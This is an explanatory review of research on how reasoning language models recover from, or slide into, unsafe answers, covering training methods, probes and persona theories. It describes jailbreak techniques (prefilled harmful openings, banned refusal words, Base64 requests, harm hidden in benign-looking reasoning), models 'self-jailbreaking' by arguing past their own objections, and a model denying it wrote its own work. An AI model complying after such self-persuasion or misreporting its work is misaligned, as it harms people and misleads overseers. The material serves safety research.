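Training makes continuations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose 4 of 16 continuations from an unsafe opening end safely and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe continuation has an advantage of about 1.7 and each unsafe one about −0.6. If all 16 end the same way, their rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to training.

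Peng and colleagues trained two of the DeepSeek models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings, RECAP improved safety by an average of 12.3% on open requests and 21.0% on disguised ones. The models also became more helpful on harmless requests and kept their ability in mathematics. In the tests with disguised requests, the models wrote all their own reasoning, so the benefit wasn't limited to cases where they were given a flawed opening. The trained models also revised their reasoning partway through more often.

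### Training on the model's own unsafe reasoning

A model's mistakes may differ from those in another model's reasoning, and they change as it trains. Self-ReSET therefore collects unsafe traces from the model during training.

A separate guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, reads each trace and labels every token by whether the text up to that point is safe. Two unsafe labels in a row mark the trace as unsafe. The software cuts an unsafe trace at the first unsafe token and stores the beginning with the request in a list of at most 256 entries. When the list is full, each new entry replaces the oldest, which keeps the stored mistakes close to those the model currently makes.

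The model then has to continue from the stored beginnings, and training returns to fresh requests only when the list is empty. A safe answer earns a reward of 1 unless it refuses a harmless request, and all other answers earn 0. The software never stores a trace that started from the list, because errors could then build on one another.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models this way on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. They used different judges for training and testing, so a model couldn't score well just by learning the training judge's quirks. The table shows the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests.

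| Training | DeepSeek Qwen 7B | DeepSeek Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 48% | 49% | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning without unsafe openings | 71% | 88% | 83% |
| RECAP | 75% | 93% | 80% |
| Self-ReSET | 91% | 95% | 95% |

RECAP and Self-ReSET differed much less on openly harmful requests. The Self-ReSET models still answered at least 96% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and their mathematics scores hardly changed.

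The researchers also started the models' reasoning with unsafe traces of various lengths, which the models themselves had produced on WildJailbreak. These are the shares of safe answers after the shortest openings and after complete traces:

| Model | RECAP, 50 tokens | RECAP, full trace | Self-ReSET, 50 tokens | Self-ReSET, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 39% | 15% | 75% | 40% |
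| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 72% | 41% | 82% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60% | 41% | 88% | 81% |

The models recovered less often as the unsafe reasoning got longer, as they do in visible answers, though the decline was small for Qwen3 trained with Self-ReSET. They did much worse when an attack hid the harmful purpose inside reasoning that looked harmless. Under that attack, the two DeepSeek models trained with Self-ReSET answered safely 23.5% and 37% of the time, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP.

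Training on the model's own unsafe reasoning may not be why Self-ReSET did better. RECAP's openings have a fixed length, while the guard cuts Self-ReSET's where the reasoning turns unsafe, so the methods also differ in where the model takes over. Zhang and colleagues also had to rebuild RECAP from Meta's description because the code wasn't yet public. Their version improved only slightly on ordinary reinforcement learning, and on Qwen3 it did worse. Meta had found much larger gains, so the comparison may be unfair to RECAP.

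When the researchers checked the guard against GPT-4o on 2,935 partial traces, 94.2% of the traces it flagged were unsafe, but it missed 904 other unsafe traces, about a third of the total. Self-ReSET therefore gives the model little direct practice with unsafe reasoning that the guard can't recognise.

### Does recovery training reduce unsafe starts?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their training also taught models to avoid unsafe reasoning in the first place. Their evidence is one pair of traces responding to a request for a persuasive news article about an invented recording of a politician. The original model's trace planned the article from the start. The trained model's trace discussed the ethics and never began a plan, and the model refused. This shows that the trained model can start safely, but one pair can't establish that it does so more often. The researchers also measured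 how often unsafe traces led to safe answers. This recovery rate rose substantially, but it doesn't show how many traces became unsafe.

A trace that begins unsafely and recovers earns the same reward of 1 as a trace that is safe throughout. Young's formula for how strongly training pushes the model towards a choice gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the model starts unsafely on 40% of fresh requests and recovers from a fifth of those starts, while safe starts always end well. The push towards starting safely is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.19. Once the model recovers 95% of the time, the push falls to 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.012. Training would therefore discourage unsafe starts early on, then largely stop as the model got better at recovering. The stored beginnings add no direct push, since the model doesn't choose how they start.

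### Reasoning towards compliance

A model can also reason its way from recognising harm to complying. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied nine models that developers had trained to reason, mostly about mathematics, science or code. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 requests that Meta also used. Afterwards, the rate was between 60% and 95%, although the requests were undisguised and the training material wasn't harmful.

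In roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the trace contained at least one sentence in which the model justified dropping its own objection. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In over 85% of these cases, the model had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal earlier in the trace. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models tested on this were right at least 95% of the time. GPT-5 identified the self-jailbreaking sentences, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own for 250 traces.

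The overall rates depend on the test. For the DeepSeek Llama model, Peng and colleagues found that 42% of answers to the same requests were unsafe, well below 60%. They used a different judge from Yong and Bach, who also fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, which could have cut off some late reversals.

The researchers propose that training on reasoning made the models more inclined to comply in general, and that the sentences of self-persuasion then made a particular request seem less harmful. To test this, they extracted one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm from the model that s1.1-7B was built on. In 102 examples of self-jailbreaking in s1.1-7B, the compliance score rose by an average of 3.1 across a self-jailbreaking sentence, and the harm score fell by an average of 2.9. Both scores barely changed when the researchers kept everything before that sentence and had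 the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no such argument.

So the content of the sentence affected the model's internal state, though this comparison doesn't show how many answers would have become refusals. When the researchers used activation steering to strengthen the direction for perceived harm just after the sentence, the model refused more often, and stronger steering increased refusals further.

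Very little safety data was enough to prevent most of the harmful answers. Yong and Bach repeated the original model's training on 1,000 reasoning examples and added 50 chosen at random from a set in which a model reasons about safety policies before it answers. The new model refused over 95% of harmful requests and was as good at mathematics and science as the original. About 37% of its safe answers still followed a trace in which it had argued for complying, so the training seems to have made the model less likely to act on such arguments without eliminating them.

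### A refusal signal that collapses at the end

Some models may keep a strong internal tendency to refuse throughout their reasoning and lose it just before they answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal from a model's internal activity and applied it to every token of the reasoning trace. In models that performed poorly on safety tests, the predicted probability of refusal rose about as high as in safer models and stayed there until the last few tokens, which include the marker that closes the reasoning, where it dropped abruptly. Safer models such as Qwen3's reasoning versions showed little or no drop.

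The drop contrasts with a result in *Any-Depth Alignment*, where inserting the markers that open a new turn made models much more likely to refuse. The difference may come from the models' training, in which refusals often follow the start of a turn, while in mathematics and code an answer nearly always follows the end of the reasoning. Neither study tested this explanation.

The probe may have detected harm rather than an intention to refuse, since Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Its high readings during the reasoning would then mean only that the model still represented the request as harmful, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from refusing.

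Experiments on the attention heads give better evidence that something suppresses refusal at the end of the reasoning. A small number of heads worked against refusal at the last tokens, and disabling about 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. Closing the trace early also made the drop smaller and refusals more common, which is hard to explain if more reasoning always gives a model more chances to switch to refusing.

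Yin and colleagues also picked the 700 training examples with the largest drops from a set of 40,000. Training on these reduced harmful answers to one set of requests from about 32% to 5% in one DeepSeek model and from 31% to 3% in another, close to the result with all 40,000. A random sample might have done nearly as well, given how much Yong and Bach achieved with 50 random examples.

The collapse and the self-persuasion could explain different failures. In Yong and Bach's tests, at most about 60% of the harmful answers followed any argument for complying, so many models must have complied without one.

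### Assessing the conversation first

*ShallowDefend*, a study by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Davis, trains a model to resist attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Before each reply, the model writes a line about what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then states its decision on the next line as either "COMPLY" or "REFUSE". In the simpler version of the training, the reward depends only on whether that word is right for the conversation and whether a reply follows it.

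The share of safe replies rose from 60% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46% to 93% for Qwen3 8B. Instructing the models to use the format, without training them, achieved only 66% and 72%. The models also refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama's refusal rate on these rose from 10% to 20%, and Qwen's from 7% to 26%.

The earlier finding that this training acts mostly on the assessment and the decision, not on the first few tokens, rests on indirect evidence. The researchers measured KL divergence along replies from the original model. Those replies contained no assessment or decision, so the divergence peaks where a decision usually appears, not at an actual decision.

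A model trained without the format's decision line was less safe on every test than one trained on the full format, and it did worse than the original model against attacks written by people. A model trained without the assessment lost much less safety but refused more harmless requests. The assessment seems mainly to help the model decide accurately, while the written decision does more to keep the reply safe.

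### Does the written reconsideration cause the refusal?

When a model writes that it should reconsider and then refuses, those words may have caused the refusal, or the refusal may already have been determined inside the model, with the words as a by-product. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested how much refusal depends on the reasoning text, using 1,946 requests that ranged from clearly harmful to borderline. Four models each wrote five reasoning traces per request and five answers per trace. If refusal were determined before the reasoning, answers to the same request should have varied as much within one trace as between traces. Fixing the trace removed much of the variation in all four models, and almost all of it in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

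For some requests, the first sentence of the reasoning trace largely determined whether DeepSeek's Llama model would refuse. The researchers gave it different openings for a request about identity theft and sampled 15 continuations of each. One opening treated the question as the model's own, and the model almost always complied. Another noted that someone was asking the model the question, and the model refused every time. A third also treated the question as the model's own but usually led to refusal, so whose question it seems to be doesn't fully explain the difference.

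The openings had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek's Qwen model, which was distilled from the same teacher. In gpt-oss-20b, whose safety training included reasoning about policies, the outcome settled more gradually. The researchers suggest that distilled models may have learned the form of deliberation without all of its function. The models also differ in size, so distillation may not explain the difference.

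These experiments show that the trace affects the answer, but they don't isolate the effect of the sentence in which a model reconsiders. A closer test would be to replace only that sentence with a neutral one and count how often the model still refuses. The results from Self-ReSET suggest that it sometimes would. Qwen3 gave safe answers 81% of the time even after a complete unsafe trace, and if it went straight to its answer, it wrote no reconsideration first.

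*ShallowDefend* comes closest to separating the effect of the written words from that of the rest of the model. In 104 attack conversations, the researchers replaced the assessment and decision with standard text that ended in either "REFUSE" or "COMPLY". Even the untrained models gave only safe replies when the text ended in "REFUSE". They became far less safe when it ended in "COMPLY", but the trained models still gave safe replies much more often than the untrained ones. The written decision can therefore cause a refusal, and after training the model can refuse even when that decision is "COMPLY".

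However, a written decision to refuse doesn't protect the reply for long if someone else writes what follows it. The researchers kept "REFUSE" in place and prefilled the start of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a few prefilled tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model resisted short prefills well, but its resistance weakened as they got longer. Training made only a marginal difference to Qwen.

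## Competing tendencies, pattern completion or a character

Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku had "two competing tendencies" once it had written "To make a bomb". It could refuse, or it could finish the explanation it had started. Other researchers would say Haiku may have been completing a familiar pattern of text, or writing the part of a character, a responsible assistant who would not go on. These descriptions overlap more than they seem to, but they lead to some different predictions.

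### Objectives that pull apart

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributed many jailbreaks to "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a user can write a request that makes these aims conflict.

In one jailbreak, researchers told GPT-4 to begin its response with an enthusiastic sentence. GPT-4 complied because the instruction looked harmless and training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions. In pretraining text, a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so GPT-4 went on to answer the harmful request. When the researchers asked it to begin with "Hello!" instead, the harmful answers stopped. In another jailbreak, they banned the words that refusals usually contain. When they reversed those rules, for instance by inviting GPT-4 to apologise, it gave no harmful answers to the test requests.

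Wei and colleagues write that once a response has started, pretraining "heavily favors continuing over an abrupt reversal". This explains why reversals are uncommon, but not why they happen. Safety training must sometimes outweigh pretraining partway through an answer, but Wei and colleagues don't establish when.

An objective is also something developers optimise, and the trained model need not contain a separate part for each one. Deng and colleagues offer some evidence that Llama2-Chat does contain partly separate parts, since some of its attention heads favoured continuing and others favoured refusing. They describe a competition between the model's "continuation drive" and the defences it acquired in safety training, and they built a defence on this idea. For each token, the software runs the model three times and combines the results:

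new score = ordinary score + α × (score with safety heads strengthened − score with continuation heads strengthened)

The scores are logits, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose only two words are possible. In the ordinary run, "However" scores 2 and the next word of the harmful answer scores 4, which gives "However" a probability of 12%. Strengthening the safety heads changes both scores to 3, and strengthening the continuation heads changes them to 1 and 5. If α is 0.5, the corrected scores are both 3, and the probability of "However" rises to 50%.

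### The likeliest next words

A sceptic can explain a reversal as pattern completion, without assuming that tendencies to answer and to refuse compete in the model. In ordinary writing, a warning often follows a sentence about something dangerous, and chatbots' refusals have added many more examples to the text that models learn from. A model that has learned this pattern will sometimes write "However, I cannot" after a harmful sentence, just as it will sometimes write "Yours sincerely" at the end of a letter.

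McKenzie and colleagues take this possibility seriously in their study of off-topic answers. Llama-3.3-70B started over much more often when they told it to watch for lapses. The instruction may simply have made phrases like "wait" more likely, so they don't conclude that it engaged a process that monitors the answer. Some of the 26 features they linked to restarts also look like features for organising or repairing a text. But those features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in baseline responses, and their activity fell after the correction began. They therefore seem to respond to the answer's subject as well as its wording.

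How much pattern completion can explain depends on what counts as a pattern. Under a strict definition, patterns consist of words and punctuation. A looser definition also includes concepts, such as a request for something dangerous in a conversation with an assistant. An explanation based on the looser definition is very hard to refute, because almost any regular behaviour completes some pattern.

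### A character who would stop

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. It treats the underlying model as a simulator, an idea that had spread online the year before. The model can continue a text in the voice of any of the many characters in its training data. A chatbot's hidden instructions introduce a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that assistant would. On this view, a model that starts to answer a harmful request and then refuses would be doing what such an assistant does on realising where the answer is heading.

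According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model doesn't choose one character in advance and stick to it. They compare it to someone playing twenty questions without having picked an object. Each answer has to fit the earlier ones, and if the user asks for the final answer again, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, "Sure" could be the first word of an assistant who helps with anything or of one who has misread the request, and the later words determine which.

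Their paper is about base models, but chat models seem to settle on an answer sooner. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight open questions, such as a request to think of a sport. On every question, answers from the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B covered fewer topics than those from the base version.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a chat model learns many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They distinguish the Assistant from the model that writes it, much as a reader distinguishes a character from an author. In their account, a compliant opening usually leads to a compliant answer because the model infers from the opening that the Assistant is complying.

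The character account can explain both a model that continues answering a harmful request and one that stops and refuses, which makes the account hard to test. Marks and colleagues discuss a case resembling a reversal, in which someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning trace but began its answer with "No" and called the sum incorrect, then corrected itself and apologised. They acknowledge that people rarely behave like this over simple facts. Their best guess is that the model expected the Assistant both to know arithmetic and to say "No" to questions of this sort, and portrayed the Assistant badly because these expectations were incompatible.

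A harmful request could create a similar conflict between an assistant who helps and one who prevents harm. But a strong tendency to start with "No" would explain the arithmetic just as well without a character.

Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that later training takes a model beyond simulation to what they call "enaction". Developers train the model mainly on the Assistant's words, so it may come to treat those words as its own actions. Their evidence is that chat models are more certain on their own text. The base version of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 showed almost none of this extra certainty. It appeared only in the assistant's turn after supervised fine-tuning, and outside that turn too after direct preference optimisation.

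Researchers also had Llama write as one of eight characters and read the text as another. It was most certain when it both wrote and read as the default Assistant. This is some evidence that the Assistant is more than just one role among many, but training also covered this role the most. That familiarity alone might produce the same result, and the researchers think it contributes.

### Two senses of "drive"

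Part of this disagreement is about what "drive" means. A model's drive to continue may mean only that something inside it makes certain next tokens more likely, or it may mean that the model has a goal, which it pursues in different situations and by different means. Marks and colleagues use "agency" for roughly this stronger idea, which involves preferring some future states, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring the preferred states about. The push that Deng and colleagues measured is a drive only in the weaker sense.

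A push of that kind is compatible with pattern completion. In an invented model, let P be the probability that the next word is "However", and suppose that

ln(P / (1 − P)) = −6 + 3 (if the text so far is harmful) + 3.5 (if a sentence has just ended)

This gives four probabilities:

| Text so far | In the middle of a sentence | After a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.2% | 7.6% |
| Harmful | 4.7% | 62% |

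We could call this a contest, in which the harm makes "However" more likely and the unfinished sentence makes it less likely. A model could also learn these four numbers just from how often "However" appears in each kind of place in its training text. Both accounts can be true, because the first describes how influences combine inside the model and the second describes how the model learned them.

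These four numbers are not enough to show that Haiku has the goal of withholding dangerous information. If it did, blocking one way of refusing should lead it to refuse in another. The results were mixed, because when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "new sentence" features, Haiku refused in another way only if they also held its attention fixed.

If a model has a goal, that goal should also affect what it writes when it isn't answering a request. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to choose over other tasks, and tails meant helping to poison a city's population. Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and sides, it was generally more likely to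 write the side assigned to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

The model was writing the user's words, so a habit of refusing in its own turn can't directly explain this. The behavior looks like a preference that extends across situations, which is part of having a goal. Marks and colleagues point out a more modest explanation, that the Assistant's traits may have carried over into everything the model writes, so that events in its text tend to go the way the Assistant would like. The experiment also doesn't show the model reasoning about how to produce that outcome.

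### Predictions and results

The table shows what each account predicts in four kinds of experiment. It uses the strict version of pattern completion because the looser version can fit nearly any result.

| Experiment | Competing tendencies | Patterns of words and punctuation | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change internal features but keep the text | strengthening features for harm brings the refusal forward | only features for wording and punctuation matter | features for the kind of character matter |
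| Replace the model's own text with foreign text | little change if the harm is the same | little change if the wording is equally familiar | the model turns back from text that is out of character |
| Change the sentence structure but keep the harm | the refusal comes earlier or later | large change | little change |
| Use an unfamiliar form or language | reversals wherever safety training carries over | reversals mostly disappear | reversals persist |

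The experiments on internal features count against the strict pattern account, because strengthening the "make a bomb" feature made Haiku refuse even though the text was the same. They don't distinguish between competing tendencies and patterns made of concepts. The character account has some indirect support from experiments, cited by Marks and colleagues, in which moving a model's activity away from its usual state as the Assistant seemed to make it forget that it was an AI assistant. Marks and colleagues report no attempt to do this during a reversal.

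Wang and colleagues found that a model's resistance to foreign text depended on whether the text opposed the model's preference and hardly at all on style. Either a tendency towards a particular answer or a character with settled preferences would explain this, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two without access to the models' internals. The character account's prediction is also uncertain. Out-of-character text might make the model object, but Shanahan and colleagues expect the character to change in response to the conversation.

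Sentence structure clearly affects whether the model refuses. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to answer the puzzle without punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective, and in the example they published the model never refused. Kim and colleagues' experiments on neurons that respond to punctuation also suggest this. A simple character account has trouble explaining the result, because people who object to helping with a weapon might finish their sentence before refusing, but few would keep giving instructions because they couldn't use a full stop. The result is equally consistent with competing tendencies and word patterns.

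Results conflict for harmful requests written in unfamiliar forms. Wei and colleagues wrote such requests in Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and an early Claude model could read it and often answered. The researchers call this mismatched generalisation, meaning that pretraining had taught the models to follow these requests but safety training had not taught them to refuse. The jailbreak worked best when the models also answered in Base64. The researchers take this as a sign that the text a model has already written helps it refuse when that text is in plain language.

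Both models date from 2023, and unusual text can also have the opposite effect. Haiku, for instance, refused the harmless question in which Anthropic researchers had spelled out the word "bomb". Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a numbered list of instructions for producing a biological weapon, outside any conversation, and it changed the subject immediately every time. The model abandoned the harmful text without refusing, even though the text was very unlike the chats it was trained on and gave it no stock phrase to complete.

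None of these experiments counted reversals in other languages. Wei and colleagues mention claims that safety training carries over between languages, and they advise caution about how far. A useful experiment would give a model the same harmful opening in English and in a language that its safety training hardly covered, after checking that it recognises the harm in both. If the model then refused equally often in both languages, the strict pattern account would be hard to defend. If it refused only in English, we still wouldn't know whether it lacked the phrases for refusing in the other language or its tendency to refuse had not carried over.

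### Does a late refusal reveal true values?

A late refusal may be better evidence of a model's values than an immediate one. An immediate "I cannot" could be a stock phrase, whereas a model that refuses partway through does so against its own preceding words. Similarly, we learn more about people's values when they resist pressure than when they face none. The coin-toss results support this view, because they suggest that some models' preferences extend beyond stock refusals. So does Wang and colleagues' finding that every model they tested resisted inserted text more often when the text opposed the model's preference.

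However, a late refusal can depend on details unrelated to values. Punctuation affected whether Haiku refused, and changing one word of the puzzle affected when it refused. When Haiku refused the harmless question about detecting bombs, it wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives, so any values the refusal expressed concerned a request the user had not made.

A model's statements about itself are also weak evidence. Opus 4.5 correctly disowned the inserted boasts about fraud, describing them as things it would never say. But in Wang and colleagues' coding tests, the later Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work.

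The argument would also have to apply when a model moves from recognising harm to complying. Yong and Bach's models identified requests as harmful, then produced arguments for complying and did so. If the end of a response reveals a model's values, these models valued helping criminals. A single response seems too little to reveal a model's values, especially when the same opening leads to refusal on one run and compliance on the next. If models have values at all, the term should describe what they do consistently across many situations.

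### Does early compliance reveal an unsafe self?

The opposite inference is that the compliant opening shows what the model is really like, and that safety training only covers it up. Qi and colleagues' tests give this view serious support. Llama 2's base model answered most harmful requests, and a little training on harmful examples made the chat model answer them again. In the middle of a harmful answer, the base and chat models' predictions were much alike.

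A popular image of this idea is the shoggoth, a tentacled creature wearing a friendly mask. In the strongest version, the creature has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. Marks and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human examples. They think that much longer post-training could give language models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character.

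A compliant opening is poor evidence of an unsafe self beneath the assistant character. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a jailbreak shows the base model can produce unpleasant characters, but they deny that it reveals an agent with its own agenda. They write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". The behaviour of base models supports their view. Kissane and colleagues' base models refused about half of the harmful requests they received, and Qi and colleagues' base models rarely gave a harmful answer after a five-word refusal. If there were an unsafe self underneath, it would be odd for five words to change its behaviour so much.

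Another, more ordinary explanation for Haiku's compliance is that it started to answer before it had connected the topic of bombs with the request for instructions. The opening therefore doesn't show that Haiku would comply after recognising a request for help with a weapon. This explanation accounts less well for the harmful details that followed, because features for making a bomb were active by then.

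If there were a hidden agent, we might see signs of it when the model isn't playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. The model continued the sentence as though it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. They count such results as evidence against the strong shoggoth view, because the model shows no more sign of coherent goals outside conversations than a base model does. These results can't rule out a hidden agent, though, because one that was careful to hide would also leave no sign.

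The model might also switch between characters, a possibility that lies between a single character and a creature behind a mask. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob when asked about the Games, in which case neither character is lying. A model that starts to answer a harmful request and then refuses might likewise be switching from a character who helps with anything to one who refuses, and the compliant opening would then be no more the model's real self than the refusal.

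### "Catching itself"

Lindsey and colleagues write, in quotation marks, that Haiku "catches itself". The phrase describes the behaviour accurately, since Haiku's own words activated features for harmful requests and it stopped complying soon afterwards. It also suggests that Haiku noticed something, perhaps with some alarm, but the trace does not show whether Haiku experienced anything of the kind.

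The model's wording doesn't settle this either. Llama-3.3-70B wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", but models learn from text in which people often write such things. Marks and colleagues give examples of assistants that refer to "our ancestors" and describe themselves as chuckling, claims about a human life that no model has had. They consider it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have conscious experiences. A reversal does little to reduce that uncertainty. Qi and colleagues used a small set of written examples to train a model to turn back, and the procedure didn't depend on whether the model experienced anything.
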